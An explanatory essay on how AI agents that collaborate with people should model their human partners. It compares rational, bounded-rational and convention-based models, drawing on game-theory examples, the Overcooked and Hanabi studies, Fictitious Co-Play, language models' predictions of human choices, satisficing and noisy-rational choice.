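# Bounded rationality or social norms: how artificial agents should model the people they work with

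## What an artificial partner has to predict about people

Human–AI collaboration is the study of how people and artificial agents can carry out a task together. Much of the work concerns robots that share a room or a road with people, and programs that play cooperative games with them. Such an agent has to choose its actions while the person is still choosing theirs, so it has to predict what the person will do. Many agents do this by assuming that the person is rational, and they often coordinate badly with real people. Researchers have proposed modelling people instead as optimisers with limited computation, memory and foresight, or as followers of shared rules.

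### Policies, best responses and partner models

A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences, including how others will respond. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, either one action or a probability for each possible action. People have policies in this sense too, whether or not they could write them down. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to build planning agents. The agent learns a model of how the world changes when it acts, then searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over time, averaged over the possible outcomes. When a person is part of that world, the agent's model must include a partner model, which predicts what the person will do in each situation.

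The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given what the agent predicts the other party will do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single definition of a rational agent across the field. Here the term describes behaviour, and a perfectly rational party always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

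An agent that wrongly assumes people play perfectly still has a guaranteed minimum score in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can do badly in a cooperative game, where both sides receive the same payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small examples. In the zero-sum example, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the move that guarantees it 3 points. The human blunders, and the agent gets 7. It might have scored even more by anticipating the blunder, but it could not have scored less than 3. In the cooperative example, the agent picks the branch that pays 8 if the person makes the best move. The person makes the other move, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

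An agent can develop a model of its partner without anyone writing one by hand. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) used agents with a general-purpose memory, a reward for the task and no separate incentive to model anyone. The researchers concluded that the demands of flexible cooperation can be enough to produce partner modelling.

### The doorway

A person carrying a load and a robot meet at a narrow doorway, coming from opposite sides. Each can go or wait, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. They share one reward, which depends on what both do:

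| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | −10 | 10 |
| Person waits | 10 | 0 |

Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (2019), includes two projects on doorways. It distinguishes encounters in which the robot defers, the person defers, or neither defers and they deadlock.

Game theorists look first for an equilibrium, a set of actions, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing only its own action. Suppose the person goes and the robot waits, which gives a reward of 10. This is an equilibrium because the reward would fall to −10 if only the robot switched, and to 0 if only the person did. The pair in which the robot goes and the person waits is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two pairs are not equilibria, because if both go, either could raise the reward by waiting, and if both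 wait, either could raise it by going.

That leaves two joint plans, each worth 10. Even if both parties are perfectly rational and each knows this about the other, that does not determine who should go. The robot's best response is to go if the person waits and to wait if the person goes, and the person's best response to the robot is the same. Each could reason about the other's reasoning indefinitely without reaching an answer. The load does not help either, because it is not part of the payoffs.

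Some games with several equilibria are easier to resolve than the doorway. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a cooperative game with one equilibrium worth 2 and another worth 1. Two parties can get stuck at 1, because neither can improve the outcome alone. But aiming for the best joint plan picks out a single answer in this game, whereas at the doorway more than one plan is tied for best.

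The parties could treat each other alike by choosing at random. If each goes with probability one third, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. But the average reward is only 3⅓, a third of what either definite plan yields, because exactly one party goes in four encounters out of nine and both go in one out of nine.

### Conventions

People pass through doorways all day with much better odds than that, and convention is a natural explanation. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because they expect others to follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its modern form in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the standard view in philosophy.

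The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions for when a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention. Everyone must conform to the regularity and expect everyone else to conform. They must have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions, and prefer that all conform if all but one already do. A convention is arbitrary because there must also be an incompatible alternative that they would have preferred to follow if the others had been following it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right meets these conditions, as driving on the left would.

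A doorway convention can't be as simple as a driving one, because "everybody goes" and "everybody waits" both fail. It has to depend on a difference between the two parties that both can see, as in "whoever arrives first goes" or "whoever is carrying something goes". Either rule earns 10 every time if both parties follow it, but the two rules conflict when the robot arrives first and the person is carrying something. Designers sometimes choose the rule themselves. For example, *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a narrow doorway test in which the robot should wait outside if the human reaches the door first.

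So a robot might know the exact payoffs, and know that the person is rational, but still not know what it should do, because that depends on which convention the person is following. Loftin and colleagues represent this in their formal model by adding, for each game, an equilibrium that the agents have already settled on and that the payoffs alone do not determine. Lewis's conditions do not include a requirement that people ought to conform. In this respect conventions differ from social norms, which people follow partly because they expect others to think that they should.

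### Shared and conflicting interests

The doorway is a shared-reward task because a single number scores the outcome for both parties. In many real encounters, the parties' interests only partly align. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that cuts out. If exactly one party rings back, that party pays for the call and gets 1 while the other gets 2; if both ring or both wait, each gets 0. Both want the conversation to resume, but each would rather the other paid. The doorway would become a similar task if the person cared about their own delay and the robot's designers cared only about the robot's. Both sides would want to avoid a collision, but each would want to go first.

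Whether interests are shared or partly conflict affects what an agent can infer from a person's behaviour. In the shared-reward doorway, a person who walks into the robot's path cannot be doing it for private gain, because no outcome is good for the person and bad for the robot. If the person really cares about the stated reward, they either misjudged what the robot would do or followed a rule that the robot's model lacks. Where interests partly conflict, the person may also be holding out for the better share, so a partner model for those tasks also has to estimate how much weight people give to their own interests.

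### Predicting people and collaborating with them

The partner model that predicts people best may not be the one that makes an agent the best collaborator, because a prediction error matters only if it changes what the agent does. These two criteria for choosing a model are often confused.

In the doorway example, let p be the probability that the person goes. If the robot waits, the reward is 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is 10p. If the robot goes, the reward is −10 with probability p and 10 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is 10 − 20p. Going is better when p is below one third, and waiting is better when p is above it, so the robot's partner model only has to predict which side of one third p lies on.

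Take two kinds of encounter, equally common. In open corridors, say, people go 90% of the time, and in crowded ones 40% of the time. Compare a crude partner model, which puts the figure at 50% everywhere, with a finer one that is exactly right about open corridors and slightly off about crowded ones:

| | Open corridor (true figure 90%) | Crowded corridor (true figure 40%) | Average error | Average reward |
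|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model | predicts 50%, robot waits, earns 9 | predicts 50%, robot waits, earns 4 | 25 points | 6.5 |
| Finer model | predicts 90%, robot waits, earns 9 | predicts 30%, robot goes, earns 2 | 5 points | 5.5 |

The finer model has a fifth of the error and earns less. A perfect predictor would earn 6.5, no more than the crude model does. These numbers were chosen to make the point, and with others the finer model would earn more. But accuracy and usefulness also diverge in practice, even where no people are involved. Lambert and colleagues named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Designers fit the agent's model to make recorded data as probable as possible, then use it to maximise a reward that played no part in the fitting. Wei and colleagues surveyed the work that followed and report that a more accurate model often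 doesn't lead the agent to choose better actions. Small errors in predicting one step ahead compound over many steps, and the search for a good policy can settle on one that scores well only because of the model's remaining errors.

An artificial partner also has to predict how people will react to its actions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulated robot car that had to merge into a lane near a simulated human driver. It compared a neural network that learned to predict the driver from data alone with a model that assumed the driver was pursuing goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions. At first, both models had data only on a driver alone on the road, and their predictions were very similar, but they led the robot to different plans. The network's predictions hardly changed when the robot's plan changed, so the robot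 let the driver pass and merged behind. The goal-based model implied that the driver would make room to avoid a crash, so the robot merged in front and received a higher reward.

A doorway robot can have the same problem. If it always waits, it will collect plenty of data on people going first but none on what they would have done if it had edged forward. To collaborate, an agent needs to predict how a person would respond to each action it might take, including actions it has never tried.

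Swamy and colleagues also found a case in which a false prediction helped. They programmed one driver to try to stay ahead of the robot car. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. Merging was the wrong choice over the few moments the robot's planner looked ahead but the right one over the whole drive, and the robot earned more reward than it did with the neural network. The researchers more or less acknowledge that this was luck, since in another setting the same errors could combine badly with a short-sighted planner. An earlier version of their task could not be used to distinguish good partner models from bad ones. In that version, the robot approached from behind to get the driver to change lanes, and most wrong predictions still had the driver moving aside, so they led to the right plan anyway.

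All those drivers were simulated. Carroll and colleagues tested agents with real people in a cooperative cooking game. One of their agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. That model predicted real players much less well than it predicted the simulated player used in earlier tests, but the agent was still a better partner overall than agents that had trained only with other agents. Those other agents in effect expected people to play as they did themselves, which was an even less accurate prediction. The agent trained with the imitation model also did less well in the two kitchens where that model was very unlike real players. In this comparison, more accurate predictions went with better collaboration, so the two questions are related, though separate.

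Adding a prediction step to an agent also doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language-model planners control a robot and a simulated human doing household chores together. Requiring each planner to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Letting each planner see what its partner was doing while they shared a room reduced wasted effort for every model tested. The simulated human was a language model, and the prediction step also lengthened the instructions, so the result provides little evidence about people. It does show that adding a prediction step can make an agent collaborate worse.

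### Two candidate answers

A robot could in principle estimate p by watching enough doorways, with no theory of why people go or wait. A theory helps when recordings are scarce. In the driving simulations of Swamy and colleagues, the neural network needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model, and it performed worse with drivers unlike those it had learned from. However, the goal-based model matched the original simulated driver exactly, an advantage that no theory of real people will have. There are two main candidates for the theory to build in.

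On the bounded-rationality view, people pursue their goals with limited information, computation, memory and time, so the agent should model them as optimisers who fall short in predictable ways. At the doorway, it would predict whether the person will go or wait from how much they value each option, allowing that they may misjudge a distance or fail to think through what the robot will do.

The social-norm answer is that people follow shared rules, expecting that others will follow them too and think everyone should. The agent should therefore work out which rule applies. At the doorway, it would predict the person's choice from the facts such rules depend on, such as who arrived first and who is carrying the load.

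## Planning for a rational partner

Designers who assume that people always take the best action don't have to study people. The agent works out its partner's best action from the rules and rewards of the task, then expects the partner to take it. Models that allow for human limits or human rules need recordings or experiments to fill in the details, which take time and money. The assumption also gives designers a standard, because a perfectly rational team has a definite best score that they can compare with a real team's. Even researchers who don't believe the assumption can use it as a first guess. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes a model of people that starts from optimal behaviour, then learns from a limited amount of recorded play.

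### Where the assumption is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can choose its strategy by the minimax rule. It finds the worst score each of its strategies could get against any opponent, then picks the strategy whose worst score is highest. The agent will get at least that score whoever it plays, so wrongly expecting the opponent to play perfectly is safe in these games.

The two sides in a zero-sum game also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. If there are several, they all have the same value, and if each side plays its part of a different one, the result is still an equilibrium.

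This suits self-play, which means training an agent by letting it play with copies of itself. Whichever equilibrium the copies reach, the agent can play its half in a game with a stranger. Carroll and colleagues note that agents trained this way have succeeded against human experts in games such as Go and StarCraft without having played a human in training. AI systems have also done well in mixed teams with people, such as in the video game Dota, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this came more from the systems' individual skill than from coordination.

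### How self-play fails when the reward is shared

In a shared-reward task, partners fail to coordinate if they play their parts of different equilibria. If the person and the robot at the doorway follow different plans, they collide or both stand waiting.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose differently. An agent in self-play starts by moving almost at random, and by chance its copies go one way slightly more often, say clockwise. Clockwise is then the best response, so training makes it more frequent, and soon the copies always go clockwise. From then on the agent never meets a cook coming the other way, so it gets no practice at stepping aside, and training never penalizes it for relying completely on its partner to go clockwise.

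Then a person walks anticlockwise. The person's plan is as good as the agent's, but neither the agent's training nor its planning treats it as one. An agent that learned by self-play has hardly ever encountered this situation, and its actions may be useless. A planner that assumes a rational partner recomputes the best joint plan from the new positions and predicts that the person will follow it. It treats every further step the person takes in the other direction as another mistake.

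Carroll and colleagues give an example with two pots, one half-filled and one with soup ready to serve. The best joint plan is for the person to add an onion to the half-filled pot while the agent serves the soup. The person instead heads for a plate, evidently to serve the soup. An agent that expects optimal play predicts that the person will turn round and fetch the onion, so it keeps heading for a plate of its own.

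A task may contain many choices like this. If ten of them have two equally good answers each, and two agents settle them independently, the agents will agree on all ten about once in a thousand pairings. The problem is severe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give only a limited number of hints about colour and number, so good play depends on a shared understanding of what a hint implies. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human teammate would have no reason to guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and these pairs scored only slightly above zero out of a possible 25. The agents had learned different conventions, and human error can't explain the scores because no people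 played in those games.

### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with people, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it onto a plate and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. The researchers designed five kitchens:

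| Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each does the jobs their side of the kitchen makes easy |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling round a loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, because neither can make and serve a soup alone |
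| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them the long way round |

Two kinds of agent learned without human data. One learned by self-play, and the other came from a population of three agents that trained with one another. In that population, an algorithm repeatedly replaced the weakest agent with a modified copy of the strongest. The researchers hoped that agents used to several partners would cope better with a new one.

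The agent that would take account of people needed a model of them, which the researchers built by behavioural cloning, or training a model to imitate recorded human actions. They recorded about 16 games per kitchen, each played by a pair of people, and the model learned to give a probability for each of the six actions in each situation. The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in one place.

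They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half. One model became the practice partner for the human-aware agent. The other, the proxy, stood in for a person in the tests, so no ordinary agent faced the same model in training and testing. In four of the five kitchens, the human-aware agent began with self-play and moved gradually to the practice partner, because agents that trained with a competent partner from the start tended to let it do all the work.

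The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well with agents like themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match the score the cloned model got when it played in their place. The human-aware agent did much better. The researchers also trained an agent with the proxy to see how much a team could achieve with this imperfect player. That team scored lower than the self-play agents did with their own copies, but well above what those agents scored with the proxy. The proxy's poor play therefore explains only part of their low scores.

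The effect was weaker with real people. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The human-aware agent did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). In some cases, people paired with the human-aware agent also scored significantly higher than pairs of people.

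Many participants had spent their time watching the agent or getting in its way, perhaps to see where it would break, and the researchers excluded 41 games from those figures. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population training remains. The study therefore provides good evidence that training only with other agents hurts performance with real people, but only moderate evidence of how much.

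Carroll and colleagues think the effect shrank because people adapt and the proxy can't. In Cramped Room, self-play agents would use only one route for delivering soup, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. This learning helps most when the agent has unusual habits. The researchers also made more tentative observations of the games. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person was busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and sometimes led and sometimes followed.

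### Planning with the right and the wrong model

The planning experiment compared partner models more directly, since a planner can use any partner model its designers give it. The search took so much computation that the experiment was feasible in only two kitchens. One planner, which assumed a rational partner, computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks at every step, took its own first action, observed its partner's action and planned again. It outscored the agents that had learned by self-play when it was paired with a copy of itself, but its score dropped drastically with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner that moved with perfect efficiency and the proxy was much slower.

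A second planner had the proxy's exact policy as its partner model and did much better. A third had the other cloned model, trained on the other half of the recordings. It often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game, and it earned little or nothing. Modelling the partner helped only when the planner had an exact model of that partner, which nobody will have for a real person.

This failure was partly technical. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made the cloned models always take the most probable action, so two cooks who blocked each other could repeat the same moves forever. The learning agent also trained with an imperfect model, but that model still acted with some randomness, and the agent did far better. A planner that treats its partner model as certain can do badly even when the model is fairly good. This weakens the case for simply replacing the rational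 partner with a more realistic one, because the agent also has to allow for the new model being wrong.

### A learned and a rule-based teammate

A team's score doesn't measure what it is like to play with an agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI teammates without telling people which one they were playing with. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play learned through a form of self-play designed to discourage arbitrary conventions. Its training randomly relabels things that the game's rules treat alike, such as card colours, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working.

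The teams' scores showed no statistical difference, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, and Siu and colleagues report that participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. This may be because SmartBot is rule-based. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), designers of rule-based agents build in conventions they have seen people use, and often an explicit model of the human player. At the time, the best rule-based agent averaged 15 when playing with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

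The study tested only one agent of each kind, so it can't show which of their many differences people were reacting to. But people disliked playing with Other-Play even though its training had already removed many of the conventions a stranger couldn't guess. Removing those conventions doesn't give an agent the ones that people use.

### Training with varied partners and in varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. Their cloned model acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. That alone might help, even if the model is nothing like a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training should also have made agents more robust and hadn't. But agents in a population learn together, and when they share a reward, this encourages them all to play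 the same way, as Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

Strouse and colleagues therefore trained 32 self-play agents independently, each from a different random start, and saved every one at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do well with the whole pool. Because the frozen partners couldn't adapt, the new agent had to adapt to them. The researchers call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

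In a test of Fictitious Co-Play, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds of a similar cooking game with agents from every training method. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups with people than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a cloned human model (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, although their preference over the agent trained with the cloned model was barely significant (p = .047). As in the 2019 study, self-play did worse than training with the cloned model.

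The cloned model was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about 16 to split. Strouse and colleagues report that it still performed comparably to theirs, better in three kitchens and worse in two. Their result shows that training with a varied pool of artificial partners can work better than training with a simple imitation of people, but a better model of people might have done better still.

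Most of the benefit came from the unskilled partners. When the researchers kept only the fully trained partners in the pool, average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks added nothing once the less trained versions were in the pool, and enlarging the pool beyond 32 agents made little difference. The unskilled partners may have helped because people, in recordings of their play, stood still for much of each game. An agent rarely encounters this in self-play but often does with untrained partners.

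However, varied partners don't automatically produce a flexible agent. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learning agents with rule-based partners inspired by human play. Most of the agents learned to play well only with the partners they had trained with, but training with one of the partners led to a much more general policy.

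Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle many kitchens, because it would need more general ways to coordinate. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens helped agents work with new human partners. Their attempt to combine this with varied partners did not perform well.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of diversity in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a pool of self-play agents across generated kitchens and saved them at early, middle and late stages of training. They then trained a new agent with this pool as its partners, again across many kitchens. During training, the new agent also had to predict the next state of the game from what it had seen so far and its own next action. The next state also depends on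 the partner's action, so the agent can't predict that state well without predicting the partner.

The first comparison used a simple task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many versions of the task handled new goal positions well but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Training on varied versions of the task had not stopped the self-play agents from forming conventions that a new partner didn't share.

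Then 73 people played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, one game with each of six kinds of agent. The combined method earned significantly more with people than any of the others, including Fictitious Co-Play, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It did this even though it hadn't trained in the test kitchens, while the agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen had. This is strong evidence for variety within *Overcooked*. But the test with people used only two kitchens, and none of the six kinds of agent had trained with a model of recorded human play, so the study doesn't compare variety with training on a model of people.

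### Whether diversity replaces a model of people

All the learning agents here have the same basic objective. Let S(π, q) be the average score when the agent uses policy π and its partner uses policy q, and let P be the probability distribution of its training partners. Training searches for the π with the highest average S(π, q) over partners drawn from P. In self-play, P contains only the agent's own current policy. With behavioural cloning it contains one model trained to imitate people, and with Fictitious Co-Play it contains 96 frozen partners. Strouse and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and network design for all their methods and changed only the partners.

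P is in effect a prediction about whom the agent will meet, so it works as a partner model even if it was made without human data. Strouse and colleagues used the random starts to represent different conventions, which resembles the idea that people follow one of several workable rules. They used the partly trained versions to represent different levels of skill, which resembles the idea that people have limited ability. Both representations are crude. For example, an untrained network moves at random, which people who play badly usually don't do. Even so, they worked better than a cloned model in five small kitchens.

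There is also evidence that the trained agent contains a model of its partner. Zhang and colleagues used the agent's predictions to work out where it expected its partner to move, and these expectations were more accurate than chance with both people and artificial partners. They could also tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, with accuracy improving as the game went on. In games with people, the same method gave results that loosely tracked how much experience of *Overcooked* the players reported.

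The agent's behaviour changed with its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearest pot needed two more onions and another pot needed only one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot, since the partner would probably add the last one. With a less trained partner, it preferred to complete the other pot itself. Removing the prediction task lowered the scores of agents from separate training runs when they played together. The researchers caution that the internal state captures a partner's general skill more than what the partner intends to do next.

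The studies therefore show that designers can sometimes build a useful model of people from varied artificial partners and let the agent learn the rest during play, not that the agent can do without a model. One weakness of this approach is that the agent has to watch its partner for a while, which does little harm in a kitchen but could be too slow at a doorway, where the first mistake is a collision. Another is that a pool of partners drawn from the task's rewards can omit things that matter to people.

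*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of the second weakness. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so self-play produces a pool of partners who all cook onion soup. No partner in the pool behaves like a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils that person's soup, although the pool contains several conventions for making onion soup. More random starts would not help, because every new partner would still pursue the same reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners when people have other aims.

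They suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) later tried this by training a model to produce many kinds of simulated partner, then adjusting it with a limited amount of human play.

### Language models as models of people

Designers can also unintentionally assume that people are rational by relying on a language model to predict what they will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models, which learn from huge quantities of human writing, accurately predict how people behave. The models tested are now several generations old.

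The researchers used a large set of recorded choices between gambles. A person might choose between $5 for certain and an even chance of $12 or nothing. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who maximises average winnings would take it. The language models, usually after reasoning step by step in writing, predicted which option people chose. The researchers then measured how strongly these predictions correlated with choosing the higher average payoff and with people's real choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

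| Model, with step-by-step reasoning | Correlation with higher average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option with the higher average payoff, so every model predicted more rational choices than people made. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

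Two details limit what these results imply for partner models. Average winnings are a stricter standard than expected utility, since someone who values the first $5 more than the next $7 can reasonably take the certain money, so some of the choices the models failed to predict may not have been mistakes. The overestimate of people's rationality also depended on written reasoning, which made the predictions too rational but somewhat closer to people's choices. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with the higher average payoff was only 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices was also lower, at 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo, also answering without written reasoning, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

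Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model sees what someone chose and infers what they like. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a language model's picture of people could seem convincing to a designer even when it predicts their behaviour badly.

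Newer experiments have used the beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone reasons that far, the best guess falls to 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. The older language models used in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, did not reason this way, and both picked 50.

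Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. When the target was two-thirds of the average, people in the original experiment picked 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people picked about 27, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00.

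A low guess can be a good one. Half of 27 is 13.5, so a guess of 12.72 is almost exactly right against ordinary people. A guess of 2 would be right only against players who reason much further than people do. Both models played closer to the equilibrium than people did, but they would make very different partners. The models also picked higher numbers when the researchers told them to act as someone less inclined to reflect, which matches how such people play. So they could imitate less strategic players, at least when asked.

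This experiment measured how the models play, which may differ from how they predict people will play. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models gave similarly rational answers when predicting people's choices and when making the choices themselves. Newer models' behavior may depend on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a wide range of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. These are again the models' own answers, so they don't settle whether newer models still overestimate human rationality when predicting what people will do.

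## Bounded rationality: people as limited optimisers

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon objected to how much economists expected a rational person to work out. Before acting, the person would have to know what each action could lead to, put a value on every outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and attach a probability to each. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do this, or could, in real choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people have. The term "bounded rationality" came in 1957.

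Simon treated a limit on computation much like a physical limit. A person's top speed and the amount they can work out before they have to act both restrict what they can do. On this view, people miss the best action because of such limits, and a modeller who knows the limits can predict the miss.

### Settling for good enough

Simon's best-known simplification is that people look for a satisfactory outcome instead of the best one. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces this idea, which Simon called satisficing, to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. In the 1955 paper, Simon gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who takes the first offer above $15,000 doesn't need to know the whole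 range of possible offers or how likely each is.

Narrowing a search can greatly reduce the number of options a person has to examine. Simon estimated that eight further moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He tried searching only for clearly won positions, and in the two games he tested he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

The same procedure works at the doorway. The person looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all good enough. If they only want to avoid a collision, any reward of 0 or more will do. Waiting earns 10 or 0, so they wait, without estimating what the robot will do. If they will accept only 10, they have to find out more about the robot first, because neither action guarantees that reward.

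Simon drew these ideas from everyday experience, not from experiments. He also accepted that people's shortcuts may not be the best available, even given their limits. Many later models assume instead that a person makes the best choice possible with limited memory or limited thought, which makes the models easier to write down and test.

### Noisy-rational choice

The simplest model in common use leaves the person's goals and calculations alone and adds errors to the final choice. It has several names, including the Boltzmann model and quantal response. In a noisy-rational model, the probability of action a is

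P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

where V(a) is the expected utility of a, and the sum covers every action b open to the person. With two actions this becomes

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(wait) − V(go)]))

When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β rises they come closer to always taking the best action. When β is above 0, they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

Suppose the person at the doorway thinks the robot is equally likely to go or wait. Going would earn the person −10 or 10, which averages 0, and waiting would earn 10 or 0, which averages 5. With β = 0.2, the person waits with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. For the robot, going therefore earns an average of 10 − 20 × 0.27, or 4.6, and waiting earns 10 × 0.27, or 2.7, so it should go.

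A robot that assumed a perfectly rational person with the same beliefs would also go, because that person would always wait. But the amount of noise can change the robot's decision. If β is 0.1, the person goes with probability 0.38, and the robot does better by waiting (3.8 against 2.4). The robot's better choice changes at a β of about 0.14. Designers can't look up the right value, because β depends on the units of reward. If they doubled every number in the payoff table, they would have to halve β to get the same predictions.

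### Choices that noise can't explain

The noisy-rational model treats errors as random, so they should scatter around the best action. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found errors that consistently lean one way. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money. Given 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of people chose the certain money. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

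Suppose x pounds are worth u(x) to a person, with u(0) = 0. In the first choice, the 3,000 is better if u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). In the second, it is better if 0.25 × u(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × u(4,000), which is the same condition divided by four. A noisy-rational person takes the better of two options more than half the time at any β above zero. So if people share the same values, the majority should choose the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times, whatever money is worth to them and however far β is above zero.

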